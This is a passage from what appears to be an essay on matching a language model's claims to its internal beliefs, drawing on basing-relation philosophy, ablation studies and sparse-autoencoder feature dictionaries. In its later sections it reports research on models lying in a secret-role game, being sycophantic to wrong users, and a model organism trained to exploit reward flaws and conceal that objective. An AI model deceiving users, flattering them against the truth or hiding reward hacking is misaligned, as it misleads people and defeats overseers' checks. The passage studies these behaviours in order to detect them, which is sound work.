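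The most common view is that a reason for a belief has to cause it, but not every cause is a reason. In an example from Alvin Plantinga, a man suddenly sees Sylvia, is so rattled that he drops his tea, and scalds his leg. His belief that he sees Sylvia helps cause his belief that his leg hurts, but it is not a reason for that belief. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain.

Deviant chains could easily occur in language models. Suppose a model represents the Eiffel Tower as being in France and therefore answers in French. French text mentions euros far more often than pounds, so the model writes "euros". Changing the belief about the tower's location would change the claim, so the belief passes the test. But the belief affected the claim through the choice of language, not as a premise about money.

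McCain (2012) tried to exclude such chains with a definition that also uses interventions. Roughly, a belief rests on a set of reasons R if three conditions hold:

1. Each reason in R is a direct cause of the belief.
2. Each is an actual cause of it.
3. The reasons in R would still produce the belief if every other direct cause were absent.

McCain's definition requires a direct cause, so the belief about the leg doesn't rest on seeing Sylvia, because the pain comes in between. But this requirement also excludes the early steps of good reasoning. If Sally infers q from p, and then t from q, her belief in t rests on q and not on p under McCain's definition. McCain accepts this, and says that her belief in t still depends on p.

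For language models we want the broader relation. If a model wrongly says "You will need euros" because it believes the tower is in the wrong city, we want to detect that dependence, however many steps separate the belief from the statement. But the broader relation also includes deviant chains, so a researcher needs another way to exclude them.

John Turri's account suggests a test. He holds that a belief is based on a reason only if the reason causes the belief in a way that manifests a cognitive trait, such as a habit of inferring in a certain pattern. If a model reasons from country to currency, changing France to Japan should produce "yen", and changing it to India should produce "rupees". No such pattern connects the people the man might see with the places where he might be hurt. Even this test isn't conclusive, because a model that answers in the local language might mention yen only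 because it had switched to Japanese. The researcher would have to repeat the test with the answer fixed in English.

Ru Ye's account adds the requirement that the reason cause the belief because the person takes the reason to support it. To show this in a model, researchers would have to find a further state that represents the link between France's currency and the user's needs, and show that the premise produces the claim because of this state. None of the experiments in this section attempted this. In a guide to this literature, Blake-Turner notes that causal theories remain popular despite the problem of deviant causal chains, and that their defenders have begun to appeal to dispositions, as Turri does.

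### Lies, recitation, guesses and false premises

A lie can depend on the belief it contradicts. Suppose a model believes that France uses the euro and wants to mislead a tourist about money, so it writes "You will need pounds". If we changed its belief to "France uses the pound", it would have to write something else to mislead the tourist. The belief in the euro therefore makes the claim more likely, and D is positive even though the claim and the belief disagree. We can use dependence to find which belief to compare with the claim, but we still have to check whether the two agree.

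Other lies don't depend on the belief they contradict. A model that writes "pounds" in a brochure because a travel firm told it to would write the same thing if it believed that the tower took pounds. Its claim depends on what it thinks the firm wants. Changing the model's beliefs about currency would therefore affect the claim in the tourist example but not the one in the brochure.

If a user asks for the opening line of a guidebook to France and the model recites "You will need euros", the answer depends on the model's memory of the wording. Changing the model's belief about France's currency should not change the answer. Someone looking for a matching belief will probably find one, because the model believes that France uses the euro, but the recited sentence doesn't depend on that belief.

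A lucky guess is harder to classify. Suppose the model has no information about when the tower opens and writes "nine" because it believes many attractions open at nine. The claim may be true, but it depends on a belief about attractions in general rather than one about the tower. Changing the hour in that general belief to ten would change the guess. If the model gives several hours about the same probability, there may be no belief that explains why it wrote "nine" rather than another hour, and part of the explanation is then random sampling.

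The definition has a gap when a true claim comes from a false premise. The model that believes the Eiffel Tower is in Rome says that visitors need euros. If we correct its belief to Paris, it still says "euros", so D is zero. If we change the belief to London, it says "pounds". The claim therefore depends on the tower being in Rome rather than London, but not on its being in Rome rather than Paris. Any result about dependence is relative to the alternative belief tested, and a test that used only Paris, the most obvious correction, would miss the false premise.

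### Two sources that are each enough

So far each claim has had one line of support. Now suppose that the model remembers France's currency and that the user's prompt also mentions it. Let the margin for "euros" over "pounds" be

a + b − 2,

where a = 3 is the contribution from memory and b = 3 the contribution from the sentence in the prompt. The −2 stands for whatever favours "pounds", perhaps the user's British spelling. Removing a source sets its contribution to zero. If these are the only two words the model might choose, the softmax function turns a margin m into a probability of 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵐ) for "euros".

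| Sources left in place | Margin | Probability of "euros" |
|---|---|---|
| Memory and prompt | 4 | 0.98 |
| Memory only | 1 | 0.73 |
| Prompt only | 1 | 0.73 |
| Neither | −2 | 0.12 |

Suppose the model always writes the likelier word. Ablating either memory or the prompt sentence alone leaves "euros" ahead by 1, so a researcher who tests the sources one at a time will conclude that the claim depends on neither. Ablating both changes the claim to "pounds". Measuring the change in probability reveals some dependence in the single tests but still understates it, because each single ablation lowers the probability of "euros" by 0.25, while ablating both lowers it by 0.86.

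The dispositional view described in *Epistemic basing relation* (Bondy, 2017) has the same defect as single ablation. On this view, a belief rests on a reason if the person is disposed to revise or give up the belief on losing that reason. A person with two sufficient reasons may not be disposed to do so on losing just one, so the view can fail to count either reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares such reasons to the legs of a table that could stand on its four corner legs alone or on a fifth leg in the middle. It concludes that a belief with two sufficient reasons rests on both, provided that neither works through a deviant chain.

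Shapley values are one way to divide the credit. They come from the theory of cooperative games, and Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, list them among the common tools of earlier work on explaining machine learning models. The method adds the sources one at a time in every possible order and averages what each one contributes. Give the model a score of 1 if "euros" is ahead and 0 if it isn't. When memory comes first, it raises the score from 0 to 1 and the prompt adds nothing. When the prompt comes first, it's the other way round. Each source therefore gets

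½ · 1 + ½ · 0 = ½.

The same method, applied to the margin, gives each source a share of 3, and the two shares add up to 6, the full difference between 4 and −2.

But equal shares can describe very different situations. If the formula is changed to a + b − 4, with a and b still equal to 3, "euros" leads by 2 with both sources and trails by 1 with either one removed. Each source is now necessary and neither is sufficient, yet the Shapley values for the score are again ½ and ½. Changing the claim would require removing both sources in the first case but only one in the second, and nobody could tell from the shares which case they were in.

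McCain's third condition does separate the two cases. When the constant is 2, either memory or the prompt is enough with everything else absent, but when it is 4, only the two together are enough. Finding this out requires testing combinations of sources, and each added source doubles the number of combinations. Yavuz could test all 4,096 combinations of twelve sources on small models, but nobody could test every combination of the hundreds of states that might influence a sentence.

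### Redundancy inside real models

*Summing Up the Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) found something similar to the additive formula in Pythia-2.8b, a small model, when it completed sentences such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of". Attention consists of many units called heads. Some heads drew on the subject and raised the scores of words connected with the tower, such as France, Paris and iron. Others drew on the words "is in the country of" and raised the scores of many countries, largely regardless of the subject. A third group did both, and the MLPs also raised the scores of many countries. France scored highest because it was the only word whose score all of these components raised.

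Some of the heads extracted facts that didn't answer the question. A head that extracts sports from athletes' names still promoted "basketball" when the question was about Michael Jordan's country. This matters for matching because a fact can be active, and even add to the scores, when the question is about something else. Chughtai and colleagues' results support the idea that models add up contributions. But most of the mechanisms they found couldn't produce the right answer alone, so the results look more like the case where several sources are needed than the case where each is enough.

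There is also evidence that models compensate for what a researcher removes. McGrath and colleagues studied a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family on 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output on other prompts, then measured how much each later layer contributed to the original answer. In some cases, a later attention layer contributed more than before. They named this the Hydra effect. Late MLPs that normally lowered the score of the leading answer also lowered it less. For ablations in the middle layers, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

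When later layers compensate for an ablation, the claim may or may not have a second source. It has one if a later layer has its own route from the prompt to the answer. If later layers merely stop suppressing the answer, the ablated component was the only source, and the ablation understates its importance.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, present evidence for the explanation in terms of opposition. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false, pairing each true statement with a false one that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. To vary this signal gradually, they defined a dose

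λ = 2(m − v) / Δ,

where v is the value they write into the neuron, m is the midpoint between its values on the two statements, and Δ is its value on the opposite statement minus its value on the original. The dose is 1 in the normal model, 0 when the neuron doesn't distinguish the statements, and −1 when it has the value from the opposite statement.

Ahmad and colleagues then measured the contribution E of 81 downstream units, such as other neurons. For 68 of them, E followed a sloping straight line, E = c + γλ. The contribution of a backup that switched on only after damage would instead stay flat and then jump. In 52 of the 68 units, the slope γ was negative, meaning that the unit supported the verdict more as the main signal weakened. They call these units counterweights. The clearest examples push against the verdict in the normal model, and ablation reduces this opposition.

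The dose also explains why ablation methods disagree. Setting a neuron to zero gives a dose of 2m/Δ, which varies between pairs of statements and can lie far outside the normal range. The experiments covered one task and a single answer word, so they can't rule out real backups elsewhere. The earlier *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that compensation was noisy and traced part of it to normalisation, a step that rescales the residual stream. Ahmad and colleagues found that rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked.

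If a model has a source that takes over only when another fails, it's unclear whether the original claim depends on it. Keith Lehrer's example of the superstitious lawyer raises the same problem. The lawyer believes that his client is innocent of a murder because the cards indicate it. He then finds a complicated argument that proves it, but his emotions are too strong for the argument alone to have convinced him. Lehrer thinks the argument could still give him knowledge. Marshall Swain tries to allow for this by saying that a belief can be based on reasons that would have caused it if the actual causes had been absent. Alvin Goldman replies that a man who believes something solely because of the cards doesn't know it.

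For language models, whether to count the standby source seems to depend on the purpose. We need to know about it to predict what a model will say after someone corrects one of its beliefs, but we should leave it out when explaining why the model said what it did. McGrath and colleagues leave open whether the layer that acts in the intact model or the layers that compensate for it should count as responsible, though they suggest that Joseph Halpern's theory of actual causality might help.

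### Prompt against memory

When the prompt and the model's memory agree, the output can't show which of them it came from, so many experiments make them conflict. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 models prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:" and recorded which city each model chose. Larger models tended to rely more on memory. A coherent passage supporting the false capital made every model more likely to repeat it. The wording of the question also had a large effect. In Qwen3-14B, replacing the question with "Of course, the capital of Poland is" changed the share of answers from memory by 95 percentage points.

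This makes it risky to infer a claim's source from what the model usually does. The values of a and b in the formula can change a lot when the same question is worded differently, so the test has to use the context in which the model made the claim.

How firmly a model has learned a fact also affects whether it follows a prompt that contradicts that fact. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) reports that a Llama model followed the prompt in 85% of conflicts about the facts it was least certain of and in 54% about those it was most certain of. The pattern held in all five models tested. Fouilhé and colleagues used how often a country's name appears in text as a rough measure of how firmly models had learned its capital. They found a clear effect in only 17 of their 31 models, and none in the largest, Qwen3-32B. Perhaps a model trained on enough text learns even obscure capitals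 firmly.

A conflict test and an ablation can give different results for the same claim. In the example with two sufficient sources, deleting the prompt's sentence leaves "euros" ahead by 1. If we instead change the sentence to say that France uses the pound, and this lowers the margin by as much as the original sentence raised it, the margin becomes 3 − 3 − 2 = −2 and the model writes "pounds". Changing the remembered fact to the pound has the same effect. Replacing a belief can reveal dependence that removing it doesn't, because replacement both removes support for the claim and adds support for an alternative. The conflict test shows that the prompt's sentence can control the claim, but not that the model needed that sentence to make it.

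The choice between prompt and memory can itself depend on a belief, namely whether the prompt is reliable. Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, told models either that the grass is definitely purple or that there is an unverified rumour to that effect. The models said "purple" much more often in the first case. To find out why, the experimenters took prompts in which the stated colour was correct and computed the average difference in activations between the confident and doubtful versions. This gave them a direction s, of length one, for authority. In the prompts with false colours, they then swapped only the part of the activation along s:

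h′ = h + (z′ − z)s,

where z is the activation's own value along s and z′ is the value from the matching prompt with the opposite authority. They repeated the swap at eight layers. It reproduced 68% of the effect of authority in Qwen2.5-7B, 56% in a Llama model and 30% in an OLMo model, while swaps along random directions did almost nothing.

This is good evidence of dependence, because every value came from a run on a real prompt. It also shows that a list of the beliefs behind "purple" should include one about the source. But the directions didn't carry over well to other topics. On questions about what objects are made of, a direction learned from questions about colours closed only 9% of the gap, while one learned from questions about materials closed 57%. In another test, directions learned from facts about either countries or US states identified authority almost perfectly in the other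 set, but changing the activations along them at any single layer barely affected the answers.

Memory and the prompt also don't have separate machinery that a researcher could switch off. In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) examined the four attention heads in Gemma-2b whose removal most increased the use of the prompt when it contained a single false sentence. When the prompt contained a whole persuasive passage, removing two of the four had the opposite effect. The effects of removing several heads didn't add up either. With a persuasive false passage, the remembered answer had a probability of 0.03. Removing the best single head raised it to 0.12, and removing a few of the best raised it to 0.24, but removing about ten raised it to only 0.14. The formula a + b − 2 is therefore a simplification, because removing one source in a real model can change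 how much another contributes.

### Whether there is one right explanation

Because of redundancy, a claim may have several correct explanations. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* on networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits, meaning parts of the network that do the task without the rest, that computed XOR perfectly. On average, each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations as a series of logic gates. They also started from two candidate algorithms and searched the network for each. This gave 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each algorithm.

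Training networks on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, but more than one remained. Méloux and colleagues leave open whether this matters. An explanation may not need to be unique if it predicts what the network does and lets someone control the network.

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found something similar in a language model. They used a standard task in which GPT-2 has to work out who receives something, as in "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for". After finding one circuit, they searched for another, penalizing reuse of the first one's connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96. Each was 100% accurate with everything else switched off. Removing either circuit and keeping the rest of the model reduced accuracy to about 46%, no better than choosing between the two names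 at random. By the usual standards, a researcher who had found just one of them would have called it the mechanism. Chen, Jin and colleagues also found a circuit with only three connections and, for each of the three, another good circuit that lacked it.

Chen and colleagues conclude that models use many mechanisms in normal operation, not only as backups. The evidence for this seems weaker than the evidence that many different circuits can do the task. A circuit that can do the task alone may not be the one the intact model relies on. Similarly, memory alone could produce "euros" even when the model was following the prompt.

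Yavuz's second experiment is closer to the problem of matching. It used questions with an unstated middle step, such as "What is the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is located?", where the middle step is France. Yavuz copied in the values of twelve neurons from a run whose correct answer was the middle step. In Qwen3-1.7B, this changed the answer from "Paris" to "France". Across three small models, it made the model prefer the middle step in 28 of 32 cases. Yavuz then tried every subset of the twelve neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer on their own.

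Such pairs existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the original margin was below 4, but in only 4 of the 13 where it was higher. Yavuz chose the cut-off after seeing some of the results, so the exact numbers deserve little weight, but the additive formula predicts this pattern. Removing either source changes the answer when the margin is 2, but removing only one does not when the margin is 4. So whether a claim seems to depend on one particular state can reflect how close the model was to giving a different answer.

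The result also depends on the size of the parts a researcher examines. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that circuits made of whole attention heads and MLPs are consistent across examples of one task but overlap heavily with the circuits for unrelated tasks. Circuits made of single neurons are specific to the task but vary from example to example. A belief would need to be both specific and consistent, so neither kind of part is an obvious place to look for one.

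A claim may still have a definite set of beliefs behind it. Two circuits with almost no connections in common could both carry the information that France uses the euro. They would be different explanations of the computation but would involve the same belief. Matching claims to beliefs may therefore be better defined than finding circuits, although nobody seems to have tested this directly. The matching is difficult when the possible explanations differ in content, for example when one is a chain of facts about France and another is a habit picked up from travel writing.

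### Answering with a set of beliefs

A claim can be matched to a single belief when changing that belief changes the claim and nothing else would have produced the claim without it. Otherwise, it is more accurate to name a set of beliefs and show which ones produce the claim together and which are alternatives. The reason log that Chalmers proposes, which links each attitude to those it helped to form, would also need to show this.

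Suppose the euro claim has two sufficient sources. One is the chain of three beliefs: the tower is in Paris, Paris is in France, and France uses the euro. The other is a direct association between the Eiffel Tower and prices in euros. The chain fails if any one of its beliefs changes, but the association remains. To change the claim, a researcher has to change one of the three beliefs and remove the association as well. That gives three minimal changes, each with two parts:

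- the tower's city and the association
- the country Paris is in and the association
- France's currency and the association

The minimal changes would correct the claim if it were wrong, so a developer who wants to fix an error needs to know them. The two sufficient sources supported the claim, and an honesty check mainly needs to identify those. The association isn't a belief about France, so the claim may rest partly on something other than a belief.

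The set of beliefs a claim depends on can grow without limit. For example, a model's advice to use euros depends on the model believing that the user is asking about travel, reads English and wants an answer. If any of these beliefs changed, the model might not mention money. Asking why it wrote "euros" rather than "pounds" excludes most of these beliefs, because they affect whether the model gives the advice but not which currency it names.

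## Looking the belief up in a precomputed dictionary of features

To test whether the euro claim depends on a belief, a researcher needs a candidate belief to change, and so far the researcher has had to guess it. A dictionary of features could supply candidates instead. Researchers build it before anyone asks about the Eiffel Tower, by finding many directions in the model's activations and labeling each one. When the model makes a claim, they check which directions are active and read the labels.

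### How a sparse autoencoder builds the dictionary

Researchers usually build the dictionary with a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The dictionaries had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features.

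The first half of the network, the encoder, computes how active each feature is. For an activation x, the activity of feature i is

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ),

where eᵢ is a learned direction, bᵢ is a learned number, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the activation from the active features:

x̂ = c + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ.

Here dᵢ is the feature's direction in activation space, and c is a learned vector that is the same for every text. Training minimises the average of

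‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes every active feature, so the network learns to use few of them. λ sets the strength of the penalty, and the length ‖dᵢ‖ stops the network from avoiding it by making the activities small and the directions long. Later designs restrict the features more directly. A TopK autoencoder keeps only the k most active features, and a JumpReLU autoencoder sets a feature to zero unless it passes a learned threshold.

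Training the dictionary produces unlabeled directions, one for each feature. To label a feature, researchers collect the texts on which it is most active, and a person or a language model describes what those texts have in common. One feature in the largest dictionary is most active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, in several languages. Sharkey and colleagues treat such a description as a hypothesis that still needs validation.

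Templeton and colleagues tested their feature labels in two ways. They had Claude 3 Opus rate how well about 1,000 texts that activated a feature matched its label, and the texts with strong activations matched well. They also set the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its maximum activation, and the model they were studying began to describe itself as the bridge.

Weak activations fitted the labels less well. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that names like "the Golden Gate Bridge feature" give a false sense of security, because the text usually isn't about the bridge when the feature is active. Templeton and colleagues reply in effect that the strongest activations influence the model most. They had more difficulty measuring how reliably a feature becomes active when a text matches its label. So the absence of "France" from the list of active features is weak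 evidence that the model isn't representing France.

### Looking up the euro claim

To find out which concepts had a feature, the experimenters gave the model a phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five most active features at the phrase's last token. Claude 3 Sonnet wrote a label for each feature, and a person judged whether any label specifically named the concept.

A lookup for "You will need euros to visit the Eiffel Tower" would have four steps:

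1. Run the model on the conversation and save its activations at the layer the dictionary covers. The model chooses "euros" while processing "need", so the activation at "need" is especially important. The user's question may also contain relevant tokens.
2. Encode each activation and list the active features.
3. Read their labels.
4. Propose a belief.

Suppose the labels at "need" include "France", "currencies" and "travel advice". A real feature in the 1-million dictionary responds to popular tourist attractions, including the Eiffel Tower, so that label might well appear too. The dictionary supplies only these concepts. The researcher combines them into a proposition, most obviously "France uses the euro", and might have proposed the same one after reading only the claim.

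The list would also be long. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token in these dictionaries, and Chalmers puts the figure for the largest dictionary at around 100. Even at 100 per token, a ten-token claim would produce about 1,000 entries, many of them repeats. Researchers can shorten the list by keeping only the most active features or by ranking features by their effect on the output.

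Chalmers suggests running an autoencoder at every token and saving the active features, which he calls feature logging. He considers it a possible step towards thought logging because nobody has to decide in advance which concepts to look for in a given text.

### Features that come close to beliefs

Some features in Claude 3 Sonnet seem to represent more than a topic. One is active on many kinds of programming error in Python, C and Scheme, including misspelled variable names and division by zero, but not on spelling mistakes in ordinary English. When the experimenters increased its activation on correct code, the model predicted an error message. When they reduced it on faulty code, the model predicted the output the code would have produced without the bug. This feature behaves rather like the belief "this code contains an error", and the model's claims about the code depended on it.

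Another feature is active on functions that add numbers. The experimenters raised its activation while the model was reading a function that multiplies 1 by 2. This made the model answer 3 instead of 2 and explain that the function returns the sum of its arguments.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found features for whether a model recognises a name. They asked Gemma 2 models, which are small models from Google, about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. For each feature in a public dictionary, they computed

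separation = share of known entities that activate it − share of unknown entities that activate it,

and the same with the two shares swapped. They then chose the features with the best separation in the worst of the four categories. One of these was active on "Michael Jordan" and another on "Michael Joordan".

To test whether the features affected answers, the experimenters asked Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown entities. Steering with the "unknown" feature made the model refuse almost every time, and removing that feature's direction from the weights greatly reduced refusals. Steering with the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly, but it could make the model invent facts. When asked for the birth date of a non-existent player called Wilson Brown, the unmodified model answered that it had no access to such information. With the "known" feature raised, it answered that he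 was a baseball player born on August 1, 1994.

When the experimenters raised the "unknown" feature on a question about LeBron James, the model's stated reason for refusing was that it was "not able to provide real-time information". The experimenters had changed a signal that the name was unfamiliar, so someone matching the statement by its content would have looked for a belief about real-time access and missed the cause.

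These interventions added a vector about twice as long as the residual stream itself, and their effects were weaker in the larger models. The experimenters found the features by comparing known with unknown entities, not by reading a list of labels, so they had to know what they were looking for. In a separate test on questions the model did answer, a feature for things being unknown or undisclosed separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 73.2%. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen case of one kind scores higher than one of the other kind, so 50% is guessing.

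### The Hypocrisy Gap

In *The Hypocrisy Gap* (February 2026), Shiromani, Chaudhury and Kunda used dictionary features to compare what a model seems to believe with what it writes. They studied sycophancy, in this case agreeing with a user who is wrong.

They first gave the model correct and incorrect answers to factual questions and asked neutrally whether each was right. From the features active just before the model replied, they trained a sparse linear classifier to tell the correct answers from the incorrect ones. The classifier's weights define a direction v for truth. In a second prompt, the user stated the wrong answer, and the model had to explain its reasoning and give a verdict on whether the user was right. The measure is

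H = T − F,

where T is the position along v of the features for the correct answer under neutral questioning, and F is the position of the average features over everything the model wrote under pressure. Both are standardised across questions. A large H means that the model seemed to recognise the truth when asked neutrally but moved away from it in its explanation.

The table shows how well H picked out the cases where the model agreed with the user. The last column covers only questions where the classifier indicated that the model knew the right answer. Brackets show 5–95% intervals.

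| Model | H, all cases | Baseline | H, model seems to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT | 0.73 (0.69–0.78) | 0.42 | 0.74 (0.68–0.80) |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.55 (0.49–0.61) | 0.45 | 0.55 (0.49–0.61) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.59 (0.52–0.65) | 0.50 | 0.56 (0.48–0.63) |

Only the results for Gemma are clearly better than guessing in both tests. The baseline compares the probabilities of the two possible verdicts before the model starts writing, and it does no better than chance, so beating it isn't impressive. The average F also includes the verdict, so H may partly reflect the answer given in the text it is supposed to explain. The tests used between 51 and 400 examples per model.

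Shiromani and colleagues say that "internal belief" is their convenient name for alignment with a learned direction, and that this direction may reflect the wording of the prompts. Even if H worked perfectly, it wouldn't find the belief behind "You will need euros", because it only detects a conflict about an answer the researcher already has.

In other comparisons, too, it is hard to separate a model's state from the text it is processing. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) reports some features that are active almost only under truthful instructions and others that are active almost only under deceptive ones. These features could represent an intention to deceive, or just the instruction. Another example is a model organism based on Llama 3.3 70B, which was trained to exploit flaws in its reward and hide that it does so. Dozens of its features were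 more active on responses that concealed this objective than on ones that confessed it. But one of them responds to phrases like "As an AI language model" and another to praise for the user's question. Both are habits of evasive writing, so these features may reveal little about what the model believes.

Rewriting activations as features doesn't seem to make deception much easier to detect either. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compared classifiers trained on dictionary features with classifiers trained on raw activations, at one layer of Gemma-2-27B. The feature classifiers did about as well or slightly worse on most of its datasets. The advantage of a dictionary is that people can read it, if the labels are right and it contains the relevant features.

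### What is missing from the list

Claude 3 Sonnet could name all of London's boroughs, but the 34-million-feature dictionary had features for only about 60% of them. Whether a concept has a feature depends largely on how often it appears in text. *Scaling Monosemanticity* estimates that a concept appearing once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live features. About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

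Activations can contain information that has no feature of its own in the dictionary. A model could identify New York City by combining "large non-capital city" with "in New York state". Similarly, a dictionary might have no feature for the Eiffel Tower but describe it through "tourist attractions", "Paris" and "iron structures", so a researcher searching for an "Eiffel Tower" label wouldn't find one.

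Some of the activation also disappears when the autoencoder rewrites it. Templeton and colleagues' dictionaries explained at least 65% of the variance, and later ones report much higher figures. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, show that these figures can be very misleading. Language models produce a few extremely large values at certain positions, partly to direct attention, and these values often depend little on the text. As a result, a single direction can carry nearly all the variance. If its share is w and the dictionary reconstructs it almost perfectly, then

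unexplained share of the total ≈ (1 − w) × unexplained share of the rest.

For Qwen-2.5-7B, 1 − w is about 0.0011. Their dictionary left 33% of the rest unexplained, but 0.33 × 0.0011 is only about 0.0004, so it scored 99.96%. Across the models they tested, the dictionaries left 12% to 33% of the rest unexplained. The information that France uses the euro is presumably in the rest.

Delisle and Tan's repair removes the dominant direction before training and adds it back afterwards. This reduced the error in the rest by about a third for Qwen, leaving roughly 22% unexplained, but by less than 5% for the other models they tested. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025), which trains dictionaries on a single domain, suggests that much of the error comes from ordinary features the dictionary hasn't learned. If so, better dictionaries could remove that part of the error.

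### Splitting and absorption

Making a dictionary larger can also split one feature into several narrower ones, a problem called splitting. The 1-million dictionary had a single "San Francisco" feature, which became two features in the 4-million dictionary and eleven in the 34-million one. Someone searching for one belief about France might have to check a dozen narrow features, each active in different contexts. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, point out that splitting can hide the general concept the model uses.

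Absorption is worse for a lookup because it makes a general feature inactive where it should be active. Jin and colleagues give the example of a feature for words starting with S that doesn't activate on "short" because a feature for that word activates instead.

The sparsity term encourages this. Suppose a model represents France and the Eiffel Tower with perpendicular unit vectors u and v. A text about France has the activation u. A text about the tower has the activation u + v, since the tower is in France. A dictionary with the features u and v reconstructs both activations perfectly, and its sparsity penalty on the tower text is (1 + 1)λ = 2λ.

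If the combined direction u + v replaces v, the dictionary still reconstructs both texts perfectly, but only the combined feature is active on the tower text, with length √2, or about 1.41. Training therefore favours this second dictionary, in which the France feature is inactive on the Eiffel Tower text. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) gives the general version of this argument. Jin and colleagues show that TopK also favours the combined feature, because using it frees one of the k places.

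In this example, the direction for France is fully present in the activation, and a probe could find it. The lookup would still show "France" as inactive, so a researcher might conclude that the euro claim didn't depend on a belief about France.

Researchers measure absorption using the first letters of words, because the right answer is always known. *Tree SAE* (2026) describes finding the direction for a letter and the features that best detect it, then counting the words on which those features fail. The review reports average absorption rates of up to about 0.35, with higher rates in wider and sparser dictionaries. Widening a dictionary to cover more of London's boroughs could therefore make its general features less reliable. Nobody seems to know whether absorption is as common for facts about countries as it is for spelling.

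Researchers have tried several ways to reduce splitting and absorption. Matryoshka autoencoders train nested groups of features, so that a small group has to reconstruct the activation on its own, but Jin and colleagues say that this worsens the reconstruction. OrtSAE penalises features that point in similar directions. Jin and colleagues instead add a penalty, computed over many texts at once, when two similar features jointly represent one concept. They report that this reduces splitting and absorption without worsening the reconstruction.

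### Different dictionaries for the same model

An autoencoder starts training from random weights, and different starting weights give a different dictionary. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their starting weights. They counted a feature as shared if its best match in the other dictionary had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means the same direction. The paired dictionaries shared only 42% of their features for the small model Pythia 160M, and 30% for Llama 3 8B, where the dictionaries were larger. Features without a match could still have accurate labels. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and the other dictionary had nothing similar.

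The missing features may not matter much. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature from one dictionary reappeared in about 75% of the others. Features that almost always reappeared tended to represent phrases and broader meanings, and they accounted for most of the performance in reconstructing activations and predicting text. Features that almost never reappeared tended to respond to fragments of words or punctuation, and removing even large numbers of them had little effect.

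Delisle and Tan found the opposite among the features whose removal did the most damage. On average, 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 had no match in another dictionary, depending on which of five models was tested, compared with 19 to 27 of a random 50. The dominant direction explains this too. Each dictionary builds it from a different set of features whose other components cancel out. Removing one feature breaks the cancellation, so the damage is an artefact of the dictionary. A researcher who used ablation to choose the features behind a claim could get a list that mostly reflects the dictionary's random start.

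Removing the dominant direction before training largely fixes the ranking. In the affected models, the share of the top 50 features that reappeared rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%, but the share for the whole dictionary stayed at 44–68%. Gerasimov and colleagues address this by pooling features from several dictionaries and building a new one from those that reappear most often, without losing reconstruction quality. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) sets the stricter goal that, with unlimited data, independent training runs should give nearly the same features and activities, apart from their order and sign.

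Until a dictionary meets that standard, it seems sensible to look up a claim in several dictionaries and give more weight to the features they share. A mismatch isn't always a problem, since two dictionaries could split the same information about France into different features. Gerasimov and colleagues found that even the unstable features occupied similar regions of activation space across dictionaries.

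### Labels and lies

DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, tested whether feature labels help to catch lies. They put models in a game where a player with a secret role could win by lying about it. All 38 models lied at least once. In a Gemma model, features with labels such as "deception and betrayal" were mostly inactive during the lies. In Llama 3.3 70B, the researchers turned more than 100 features related to deception up or down. None of these changes stopped the model from lying, although turning down a feature for bananas could stop it from mentioning bananas.

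DeLeeuw and colleagues call these findings preliminary, and they tested some models only a few times. Part of the problem may be that people expect a feature labeled for a behavior to be active when the model behaves that way. A feature that is active on stories about betrayal represents that topic, and a model can lie without thinking about it. Chalmers makes a similar point about a feature for sycophancy, arguing that a model can flatter someone without using the concept of flattery.

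An autoencoder's features can also receive plausible labels when the language model it was trained on has learned nothing. Gerasimov and colleagues cite Heap and colleagues, who found this using models with random weights, so a good label shows only that a feature is active on recognisable text.

### From concepts to propositions

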